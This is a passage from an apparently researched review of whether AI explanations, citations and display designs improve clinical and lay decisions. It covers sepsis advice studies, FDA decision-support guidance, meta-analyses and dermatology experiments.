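In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues rebuilt this model with data from 18,143 patients and showed its advice to 24 intensive care clinicians, 15 of them senior physicians. Each clinician decided on fluids and vasopressors for four real past patients while thinking aloud. They saw the first patient without AI and the second with a recommendation in words. For the third patient, the recommendation came with a SHAP chart of the patient's condition. For the fourth, it came with a bar chart of five possible treatments, each with the AI's score and how often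 past doctors had chosen it.

Clinicians chose exactly what the AI recommended in about 42% of cases with each of the three AI displays. Without seeing the recommendation, they had made the same choice in 33%, a difference of two decisions out of the 24 made with each display. Yet they rated the AI 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale with the SHAP chart than with words alone (p = 0.018). They also found cases 1.08 points harder with the chart of alternatives than without AI (p = 0.003). The displays always came in the same order, so growing familiarity or tiredness could have affected the ratings.

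The transcripts explain why the explanations changed opinions more than choices. Most clinicians didn't simply accept or reject the advice.

| Response | Clinicians | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 7 | Kept to their own assessment every time |
| Negotiated | 12 | Accepted some parts of the advice and changed, delayed or rejected others |
| Considered | 3 | Either followed the whole recommendation or decided alone |
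| Trusted | 2 | Accepted at least part of the advice every time |

A negotiating clinician might agree to give a vasopressor but give fluids first and wait an hour or two to see if they worked. Clinicians can't do this with a risk score, because a single number has no parts to accept or reject. The clinicians who negotiated rated the advice's usefulness at 4.6 out of 7, compared with 2.8 for the others.

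Precise recommendations also gave people more to object to. The middle fluid level was only 75 millilitres over four hours, because the software had divided past doses into five groups of similar size and patients received little fluid in most four-hour periods. One clinician compared such a dose to "sprinkling water on her". Eight clinicians expected the AI to follow guidelines, which call for fluids before vasopressors, and some lost faith when it did not. Eleven said they would next collect information at the bedside, such as by raising the patient's legs to see whether blood pressure responded. The AI had no access to the results of such tests, and without them past treatments can look better or worse than they were.

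Nobody knows which decisions were right, because the researchers deliberately picked cases where the AI disagreed with common practice, and no trial had tested the AI Clinician on patients. Clinicians matched the majority choice of senior physicians in 63% of cases without AI and 50% with it, although this difference was not significant. When they departed from that choice, they adopted the AI's full recommendation in only 6 of 36 cases. Combining half of one plan with half of another could produce a sensible compromise or a treatment that neither the doctor nor the AI would have recommended.

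The study had no group that saw only a risk score, so it can't show whether recommending an action worked better than giving a score alone. When asked what would make them trust the tool, several clinicians named evidence that it had improved patients' outcomes, ideally from a randomised trial in a respected journal.

### Published studies in place of the model's workings

Qian Yang and colleagues designed a decision aid around that request in *Harnessing Biomedical Literature to Calibrate Clinicians' Trust in AI Decision Support Systems* (2023). According to Newswise's *AI tool gains doctors' trust by giving advice like a colleague*, they interviewed nine doctors and three clinical librarians about how doctors settle disagreements. To settle them, the doctors looked up studies and judged how good each one was and how closely it matched the patient. The resulting prototype listed the patient's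 details on one side and the AI's suggestion on the other, followed by relevant studies with short summaries. GPT-3, a language model long since replaced by newer ones, found and summarised the studies.

The researchers made versions for neurology, psychiatry and palliative care. Doctors who tried them found the studies easy to understand and preferred them to an explanation of how the AI works. This makes sense because doctors learn to assess trials in training, but few learn to read a SHAP chart. Their preference doesn't show that they rejected more bad suggestions, though.

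A matching study can also support a recommendation less than it seems to. In the sepsis example, a trial showing that fluids save lives in sepsis is evidence for the treatment, but not evidence that this patient has sepsis. If the prediction is wrong, an excellent trial could make a bad recommendation more convincing. Software that looks only for supporting studies will also nearly always find some. Yang and colleagues intended their design to show where evidence for a suggestion was weak or did not apply, which is a good safeguard if the language model does it reliably.

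*Clinical Evidence Engine* (2021), which describes an earlier system for finding clinical literature, mentions a framework that doctors use to turn a clinical question into a search. Its four parts are population, intervention, comparison and outcome. The same parts can be used to check whether a trial fits a patient. The invented trial matches the patient with heart failure on the intervention and perhaps the outcome, but not on the population. A one-line note of this mismatch would take a few seconds to read, while the full paper might take half an hour.

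Reza Samimi and colleagues added published evidence to a diabetes-risk tool in *Visual-Conversational Interface for Evidence-Based Explanation of Diabetes Risk Prediction* (2025). The tool combines charts with a chat where users can ask why a patient's risk is high and get an answer that draws on scientific sources. In a study with 30 health professionals, most said it helped them assess a patient's risk and make recommendations. Samimi and colleagues also conclude that the evidence calibrated the professionals' trust. That would mean the professionals trusted right assessments more than wrong ones, not just that they found the evidence reassuring, and interviews or ratings alone can't establish it.

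### A longer alert with a link

For *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026) showed mock alerts to 11 emergency and intensive care staff, including six nurses. The alerts advised replacing normal saline, a common intravenous fluid, with a balanced solution for patients an algorithm predicted would benefit. Participants compared three pairs of alerts and explained their choices.

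Seven of the 11 participants preferred a thorough explanation with a link to the study over a short recommendation. Two wanted a short message with a link. The longer alert contained both more explanation and a link, so the preference could be for either. Everyone saw the pairs in the same order, and several of the researchers were involved in a trial of the real alert. With so few participants, the 95% confidence interval for the share who prefer the longer version runs from about 35% to 85%.

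One nurse wanted to see a short version first and read the studies later, when there was time. That preference may be closer than the vote to what staff would want over a whole shift.

Eight of the 11 also preferred the alert that did not mention AI, partly because they were tired of the term. In the accompanying survey, however, all 57 respondents rated transparency as important or very important. A designer can't fully satisfy both preferences. Leaving out the label may make staff more willing to read the alert, but they would not know that an algorithm had selected the patient, and the linked study may not cover that part of the recommendation.

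The survey also suggests that users resist AI advice most when the stakes are highest. Three-quarters of respondents would trust AI for a stable patient, but only 44% for a critically ill one.

### Do people open the sources?

A link helps people catch errors only if they follow it, and most people don't. In 2025, the Pew Research Center examined the web browsing of 900 US adults and found that people clicked a source inside Google's AI summary on about 1% of visits to pages with a summary. Many of those searches were trivial, and a doctor choosing a treatment has more reason to check. But doctors also have less time, and Spillner and colleagues' experiment showed that people can ignore text already in front of them.

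People trusted a chatbot's answers more when the answers had citations, even random ones, in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025). Yifan Ding and colleagues had people ask the chatbot questions and gave them answers with no citations, one or five. Some citations were relevant and others were random. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less. They chose whether to check, so some may have looked because they already had doubts, but finding an irrelevant source is also a good reason to lose trust.

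This matters more because citations don't always support the text. Kevin Wu and colleagues tested this for medical questions in *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (2025). Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements had no support in the sources it cited, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one such statement. Newer models may do better, but greater accuracy could also make people check even less, which would make the remaining errors harder to catch.

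Sources can still be useful. In the experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues in which inconsistent explanations made people more cautious, the 308 participants also relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources. Citations had the opposite effect in the experiment with physicians, making them much more likely to accept wrong advice. The two studies differ in their participants and tasks, and perhaps most importantly in what the sources offered. Readers can discover a mistake when a source contradicts the answer, but they have less reason to keep checking if the source appears to confirm it.

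Designers could make a recommendation easier to check by showing the sentence from the study that supports it, next to a line on how the patient differs from the people in the study. This follows from Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze experiments, where people used explanations that let them check an answer with little effort. The software would have to copy the sentence from the paper, because a language model's paraphrase could repeat the error the reader is trying to find.

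Researchers could test whether a recommended action works better than a risk score by giving clinicians the same cases with a score, an action, or an action with evidence. The test should include some wrong predictions, some actions that are unsuitable for the patient, and some citations that don't support the advice. Counting how many errors of each kind clinicians catch would show whether the evidence helps them judge the advice or only persuades them to follow it.

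### What US regulators expect

US rules give developers a reason to show the basis for a recommendation. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some software as medical devices, but a 2016 law exempts decision aids for health professionals that meet four criteria. The fourth is that the software must be intended to let professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets the criteria in non-binding guidance.

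To meet this criterion, the FDA recommends that developers:

- state what the software is for, who should use it and which patients it covers
- identify the data that it needs
- describe in plain language how they developed and tested the algorithm
- show relevant facts about the individual patient, including missing or unexpected data

To avoid overloading users, the guidance also advises developers to put the information that matters most for the decision first and make further detail available. This is close to progressive disclosure, but the guidance cites no experiment in which that approach improved decisions.

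Two of the FDA's examples show how much evidence it expects. Software that ranks cancer drugs can meet the criterion if it identifies the full study reports, summarises the strength of each study and identifies those that best match the patient. Similar software for depression fails because it doesn't make the full reports available or identify the best-matching studies. It therefore remains a device that the FDA oversees, but that status alone doesn't stop hospitals from using it.

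The FDA doesn't consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the fourth criterion, because the user is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. One of its examples of a device is an alert that detects sepsis, so adding a link to a trial would not exempt the alert. The time frame of a prediction can also affect whether the FDA enforces device rules for a risk score. It does not intend to enforce them for certain software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease from factors such as smoking and blood pressure, but it does if the same software predicts the risk over the next 24 hours. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the guidance still doesn't define when a decision is time-critical.

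The fourth criterion concerns whether professionals *can* review the evidence. The FDA says some developers may need usability tests to show that their design meets this criterion, but the guidance sets no minimum for how often users must open a source or notice that it doesn't support the advice. A decision aid could therefore satisfy the recommendations even if users almost never open the sources it links to.

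The guidance also barely covers summaries written by language models, which could misreport the studies that users are meant to review. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on how to assess their risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency plans to draft guidance on generative AI over the coming year.

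## Do explanations improve decisions on average, and who gains or loses?

The FDA wants health professionals to be able to review the basis for a recommendation, but its guidance doesn't ask developers to show that reviewing it leads to better decisions. Individual experiments on that question disagree. The best current estimate comes from meta-analysis, which averages the effect across many experiments, and it is that adding an explanation to an AI's prediction raises the accuracy of people's decisions very little. The average can be small even when explanations have larger effects in opposite directions, because an explanation that makes people follow right advice more often tends to make them follow wrong advice more often too.

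### Compared with what?

Suppose people working alone judge 60% of cases correctly, people who see an AI's prediction judge 70% correctly, and people who also see an explanation judge 71% correctly. A researcher who compares the last group with the first can report an 11-point gain from "explainable AI", although the explanation contributed only one point. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) describes an experiment with all three conditions, in which the predictions tended to help people but the explanations added no specific benefit.

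Other researchers ask whether a person with an AI does better than the AI alone. This is a harder test because the AI is often more accurate than the person.

Meta-analyses put results from different tasks on one scale:

$$g = J \cdot \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{s}$$

where $\bar{x}_1$ and $\bar{x}_2$ are the two groups' average scores, $s$ is the standard deviation of individual scores, and $J$ is a correction that matters only in small samples. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.5 is a difference of about 5 points.

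Three recent meta-analyses make different comparisons. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 studies from 27 articles, all with explanations. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, and about half of their results came from conditions with explanations. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covered 420 papers on generative AI, such as language models.

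| Comparison | Source | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with explanation against no AI | Haag | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Any AI help against no AI | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Any generative AI help against no AI | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | 0.53 | 0.45 to 0.61 |
| AI with explanation against the AI's prediction alone | Haag | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
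| Person with AI against the better of the two working alone | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Person with generative AI against the better of the two working alone | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | −0.35 | −0.52 to −0.18 |

Only the comparison with people who saw the AI's prediction without an explanation isolates the explanation's effect. That effect was 0.09 standard deviations, which would be 0.9 percentage points if accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 points. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who saw an explanation would outscore a randomly chosen person who saw only the prediction about 52.5% of the time.

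Even this average may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, mostly from how clearly it described the assignment of people to groups and whether it reported results selectively. The effect was 0.28 in high-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in low-risk studies. Without the high-risk studies, the average fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.06). An earlier meta-analysis of nine articles, published by Max Schemmer and colleagues in 2022, had a similar result. Haag reports that it found a clear benefit from AI with explanations overall, but only a small, non-significant gain over AI without them.

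The form of the explanation made no detectable difference (p = 0.49). The average effect was 0.11 for displays of influential inputs (including factor charts and heat maps), 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. These averages combine good and bad versions of each form. Examples, for instance, include both unlabelled photographs and similar cases with known outcomes, although only cases with known outcomes can show that the AI was wrong about cases like the current one.

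Haag also had to leave out a lot of relevant research. The analysis covers only decisions that are right or wrong, and it excludes experiments in which the same people used several displays. For example, Kayser and colleagues' comparison of heat maps and text on chest X-rays would not have qualified.

### Does it matter that some experiments included explanations?

In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found no detectable link between whether people were given explanations and how well they did with AI. They suggest that researchers may want to focus less on explanations and more on how to divide tasks between people and AI. But they compared experiments that had explanations with others that didn't, and these also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems. This is a weaker test than the comparison Haag pooled, in which two groups in the same experiment get the same predictions but only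 one gets explanations.

By contrast, *AutoAnalysis*, which covers a newer set of experiments, found that people gained more from AI when it gave an explanation (p = 0.002). This result has the same weakness, and the gain is measured against people working alone, not people using AI without explanations. The AIs that gave explanations may also have been better, or researchers may have used them for tasks where AI helps more. Vaccaro and colleagues tested many such features without correcting for the number of tests, and they describe the results as exploratory.

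AI agents did most of the work for *AutoAnalysis*, from finding papers to extracting their numbers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. An automated analysis can keep up with a fast-moving field, but a consistent error in identifying what counts as an explanation could affect hundreds of results.

### Lay people judging moles

An average effect near zero could mean that explanations do nothing, or that their benefits and harms nearly cancel out. Researchers can tell which only by reporting results separately for right and wrong advice. Xu, Hu and colleagues did this in two experiments on skin disease, described in the 2025 preprint *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead researcher's department, Columbia DBMI.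 The main published figures, as given in DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), match those in the preprint.

In the experiment with the general public, 623 people each looked at 12 photographs and decided whether they showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. They had first read a short guide to recognising melanoma. The AI was right about ten of the photographs and wrong about two. Each person saw one of four displays:

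- the AI's prediction and its confidence
- the same with a Grad-CAM heat map
- the same with three similar images, all of which had the diagnosis the AI had predicted
- the same with a few written reasons.

People were right 69.7% of the time without AI and 75.8% with it. The table shows how many percentage points each display added or removed.

| Display | All photographs | AI right | AI wrong |
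|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Text | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The displays that improved decisions most when the AI was right also worsened them most when it was wrong. In every row, the gain from right advice is about 60% of the loss from wrong advice. An explanation that helped people tell good advice from bad would have raised that ratio. It hardly changed, so the displays seem to have differed mainly in how persuasive they were.

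The exact differences are less certain than the pattern, partly because each person saw only two wrong predictions. The four displays did not differ detectably in overall accuracy. But on photographs where the prediction was wrong, text reduced accuracy significantly more than the prediction alone did, by an estimated 4.8 points after adjustment for participants' characteristics (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 9.3).

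Three dermatologists also rated how correct and informative each explanation was. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, people's accuracy rose by about 12 points more with text than with a heat map. Lay people seem to have been put off by a bad heat map but not by bad text, which fits what Kayser and colleagues found among doctors reading chest X-rays.

A separate image model made the diagnosis. The researchers then gave the photograph and the predicted label to GPT-4V, a language model that can read images, and asked it for reasons. They told it to list only criteria it was certain of, which they acknowledge may have made it sound more confident. When the label was wrong, GPT-4V rarely invented features and more often cited real but ambiguous ones, such as a slight asymmetry in a harmless mole.

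The researchers used a March 2024 version of GPT-4V, which newer models have since replaced. A newer model might detect that the label doesn't fit the photograph, or it might generate a more convincing justification for the wrong label. The effect sizes are therefore dated, but the risk remains wherever software prompts a language model to justify an answer it was given.

### At what accuracy does text pay off?

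Whether text is better than the prediction alone depends on how often the AI is right. If the effects in the table stayed the same at every level of accuracy $p$, the average changes for lay people would be

$$\text{text: } 13.4p - 21.1(1-p), \qquad \text{prediction alone: } 8.6p - 14.6(1-p)$$

The two are equal when $4.8p = 6.5(1-p)$, which gives $p = 6.5/11.3$, or about 58%.

| AI is right in | Change with prediction alone | Change with text |
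|---|---|---|
| 50% of cases | −3.0 | −3.9 |
| 58% | −1.3 | −1.3 |
| 70% | +1.6 | +3.1 |
| 83% | +4.7 | +7.7 |
| 95% | +7.4 | +11.7 |

At the break-even point, people would do worse with either display than with no AI. The AI would have to be right in at least 61% of cases for text to help, and in at least 63% for the prediction alone to help. Text therefore gives higher average accuracy than the prediction alone whenever the AI is accurate enough to help.

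Average accuracy treats all errors as equally bad, though. If the AI were right on 83.3% of 1,000 photographs, as in the experiment, showing text instead of the prediction alone would lead to about 40 more correct decisions where the AI was right and about 11 fewer where it was wrong. The prediction alone would be better if those 11 extra errors were, on average, more than 3.7 times as harmful as the 40 that text would prevent. That could easily happen if the 11 included several missed melanomas and most of the 40 were harmless moles that people would otherwise have had checked.

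The calculation also assumes that people react the same way to a good AI and a bad one, which is unlikely. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research in which people relied less on a less accurate AI even when nobody had told them its accuracy. The gains and losses would probably both be smaller for an AI that was often obviously wrong.

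### Are doctors immune to convincing text?

In the other experiment, 153 primary care doctors had a harder task. They saw 12 photographs of skin conditions and entered up to three possible diagnoses for each, with help from an AI that was right about 79% of the time. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right in 11.5% of cases. AI raised this by about 21 percentage points.

Doctors gained most from the prediction alone (25.8 points) and least from text (17.7 points), but the difference was not significant (95% confidence interval from 20.7 points in favour of the prediction alone to 4.4 points in favour of text). Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians performed best without an explanation. That is true of the averages, but with only about 38 doctors per display, the result is too weak to justify removing explanations.

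Wrong advice had almost no effect on the doctors' accuracy with any display. Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected them, and Columbia DBMI calls it a firewall. Expertise may have helped, but a simpler explanation for at least part of the result is that the doctors had little accuracy to lose, since their first diagnoses were right only 11.5% of the time. If the photographs the AI got wrong were about as hard as the others, following every piece of wrong advice would have lowered the doctors' accuracy by about 11 points at most, while lay people in the other experiment could have lost nearly 70. Accuracy also doesn't fall when a doctor replaces one wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis. To measure resistance to wrong advice, researchers would need to count how often doctors adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis.

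The doctors also seem to have given good advice too little weight. With AI, their first diagnosis was right only about a third of the time, far below the AI's own accuracy. But they included the right diagnosis among their three diagnoses in about 60% of cases, up from 16%. Many apparently listed the AI's suggestion but didn't put it first.

Xu and colleagues also recruited 320 medical students to compare people with different levels of experience on the same task. They classed participants who gave no right answers when the AI was wrong as "deferential". The share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among doctors (p = 0.037). Deferential participants also tended to be less accurate before they saw any AI advice. Among lay people, for example, their initial accuracy was 65.8%, compared with 72.5% for the rest.

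This measure doesn't separate deference from lack of skill, because someone who ignores the AI but doesn't know the answer will also be wrong when the AI is wrong. A doctor with 11.5% accuracy who ignored the AI would still have about a 74% chance of answering incorrectly in every case where the AI was wrong, and so being called deferential. For a lay person with 69.7% accuracy, the chance would be about 9%. The finding that the weakest participants deferred most therefore follows partly from the definition, and the difference between students and doctors may too.

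One apparent benefit of text for doctors was that their confidence matched their accuracy better than without AI (a correlation of 0.49 instead of 0.08), even when the AI was wrong. Among lay people, wrong advice with text made the match worse. A doctor who knows when to be unsure can order a test or refer the patient, so the better match may be useful even if the first diagnosis is no more accurate.

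### Who else gains?

Explanations can help specialists too. The dermatologists studied by Chanda and colleagues gained 2.8 points on average, but 20 of them got worse and 22 stayed the same, while 34 improved. Some of those changes will be due to chance, since each dermatologist judged only 16 images.

In a 2023 study, Susanne Gaube and colleagues gave physicians chest X-rays with correct diagnostic advice, sometimes with the relevant region marked on the image. The marking helped non-radiologists considerably more than it helped radiologists, which makes sense, since radiologists are more likely to find the region without help. Because the advice was always correct, the experiment can't show whether non-radiologists would also have been easier to mislead.

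In Kayser and colleagues' study, written explanations made doctors and medical students who were not specialist radiologists more likely to accept the AI's mistakes. General medical training is therefore not enough to protect people. They probably need to know enough about the particular task to notice that an explanation is wrong.

An explanation can also be wrong when the advice is right, as when an AI names the correct bird species but points to the wrong wing marking. Katelyn Morrison and colleagues studied this in 2024 with 136 people who identified bird species. They found that incorrect explanations and people's expertise both affected how people relied on the AI and how well they did with it. Experts are better placed to spot a faulty explanation, but they can do worse if it leads them to reject correct advice.

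### Who should go first, the person or the AI?

Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the AI's output. Half made their own decision, saw the output and decided again. The others saw the output with the photograph from the start, answered, and reconsidered their answer after the output disappeared.

Seeing the AI's output first made no detectable difference to final accuracy. The difference was 0.5 points for lay people and 2.0 points for doctors, and both could easily be chance. However, more people fell into the deferential group when they saw the AI's output first. The average increase among lay people was 8.4 points, which was not significant after adjustment for other differences. The largest increase among doctors was 19 points, in those who saw text, but that is only three or four people, because each combination of display and order had about 19 doctors. Columbia DBMI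 says that doctors became "noticeably more likely to defer", which is a stronger claim than such small groups can support.

Kokje and colleagues tested the timing of advice in three preregistered experiments. Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. In some rounds, they saw its verdict together with the photographs. In others, they saw it only if they asked for it or, in the last experiment, only after giving an answer that differed from the AI's. The experiments also included the AI's ratings of how similar the two faces were.

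None of these changes significantly improved overall performance. When the AI's verdict appeared only after a disagreement, people followed it less often. They were more confident in rejecting wrong advice, but they also rejected correct advice more often. People followed the plain verdict more when they had asked for it than when it appeared automatically, perhaps because they asked when they were unsure. With similarity ratings, however, they followed the AI less when they had to ask.

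Buçinca and colleagues found the same trade-off when they made people think before seeing advice about meals. Yet Zewe reports that the skin-disease researchers recommend having users state their own diagnosis first. That is reasonable where following a wrong suggestion would be much worse than missing a right one. With an AI as accurate as the one in the face-matching task, it will often lead to fewer correct decisions overall. Deciding first also leaves a record of what the person thought before the AI could influence them, which a hospital can later use to check whether the aid is helping.

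### Why experiments disagree

One reason is how accurate the AI is compared with the person. In their 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that when the person was better than the AI, people with AI outperformed both the person alone and the AI alone (an effect of 0.46). When the AI was better, people with AI did worse than the AI alone (−0.54). They illustrate this with work by Ángel Cabrera and colleagues, who gave people an AI that was right 73% of the time on two tasks.

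| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. An explanation that mainly makes people agree with the AI more often would help with the hotel reviews, where agreeing every time would give 73% accuracy. It would probably harm decisions about the birds, where people already used the AI well. The same display can therefore succeed in one experiment and fail in another.

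Experiments also rarely tell participants whether their decisions were right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten included a condition with feedback. Participants typically judged about 30 cases in one session, without practice or feedback on the outcomes.

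When people saw explanations but got no feedback, they did clearly worse with the AI than the better of the two did alone (an effect of −0.31). When they got both, they tended to do better (0.30), although the 95% interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can learn from outcomes how far to trust the AI.

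Feedback could plausibly help people use explanations, because someone who sees fifty heat maps and learns the diagnosis each time could find out which kinds tend to accompany mistakes. But only 24 of the 370 results came from conditions with both explanations and feedback, and none of the experiments varied feedback deliberately. Researchers may have offered feedback in tasks where people could do well anyway. In hospitals, feedback is slow and incomplete. A nurse whose patient gets antibiotics after a sepsis alert may never learn whether the patient would have developed sepsis without them.

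### How much could an explanation add at best?

Some experiments find no benefit because there was none to find. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose calculating the largest possible benefit before testing an explanation on people. Their method compares an ideal decision-maker, who uses information perfectly, in different situations:

$$\Delta = R_X - R_\varnothing, \qquad \Delta_{\text{compl}} = R_X - R_{A^H}$$

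$R_X$ is how well the ideal decision-maker would do with all the information in the case. $R_\varnothing$ is how well it would do knowing only how common each outcome is, and $R_{A^H}$ is how well it would do knowing only the decisions people made without the explanation.

Suppose 60 of 100 patients don't have a disease. Answering "no disease" every time gives 60 correct decisions. If perfect use of the patients' records would give 80, the records can add at most 20 correct decisions. Now suppose doctors already get 78 right, and no rule for changing their answers based only on those answers would do better. Even the best explanation could then add only two correct decisions, and an experiment would need thousands of cases to detect that improvement.

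Software computes an explanation from the case and the prediction, so the explanation can't contain anything about the patient that those two don't. An ideal decision-maker would therefore gain nothing from it. Explanations can help real people only because people overlook or misuse information they already have.

Guo and colleagues applied this to two older experiments. In one, people had to recognise fake hotel reviews, which they did poorly without help. Highlighting the words that influenced the AI raised accuracy by 10 points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8. In the other, people judged whether product reviews were positive, which most readers can do without an explanation. The explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. If the original researchers had made the calculation before this experiment, they would have predicted little benefit, because the explanations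 added almost nothing to what people could already tell.

In the hotel experiment, highlighting *random* words also raised accuracy, by 7 points, and the confidence intervals for random and real highlights overlap (3 to 10 and 7 to 13). Random highlights reveal nothing about the AI's reasons, but they may have made people read more carefully or made the AI look more credible. Most of the benefit of the real highlights may therefore have had little to do with what they explained. Researchers would have missed this possibility if they had not tested random highlights.

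### Does an explanation have to let people check the answer?

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation must let people verify the AI's recommendation if it is to help them make better decisions than they or the AI could make alone. The coloured paths in Vasconcelos and colleagues' mazes let people do this, but factor charts usually don't. Fok and Weld's argument would explain why most explanations add so little, and it fits the account that people check advice only when checking is worth the effort.

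Guo and colleagues disagree that verification is required. They argue that the requirement makes sense only if an explanation directly reveals the right answer, and that it leaves out what people can learn by combining an explanation with the case and the prediction. For example, a notice that the AI is unreliable can improve decisions by prompting people to use information they have and the AI lacks, even though the notice doesn't verify any particular answer.

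Chen and colleagues' experiment supports this objection, because people usually caught the AI's error when they saw that it had also been wrong about both similar cases. Those two mistakes were a reliable enough sign to act on, even though they didn't prove that the new prediction was wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' warning about unusual apartments worked in much the same way.

The two sides disagree partly because they mean different things by helping. Fok and Weld focus on whether a person can tell if a particular recommendation is right. Guo and colleagues consider average performance over many decisions, which can improve even if the person is never certain about any of them. Verification therefore seems to be the most dependable way for an explanation to help, though not the only one. Many medical predictions can't be verified when the decision is made, because nobody can check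 in advance whether a patient will develop sepsis.

The calculation that Guo and colleagues propose shows how much an explanation could help, but not whether tired or hurried people will use it. It also requires cases with known outcomes. A hospital with records of its patients, their outcomes and its doctors' decisions could still make a rough estimate before paying anyone to design a display.
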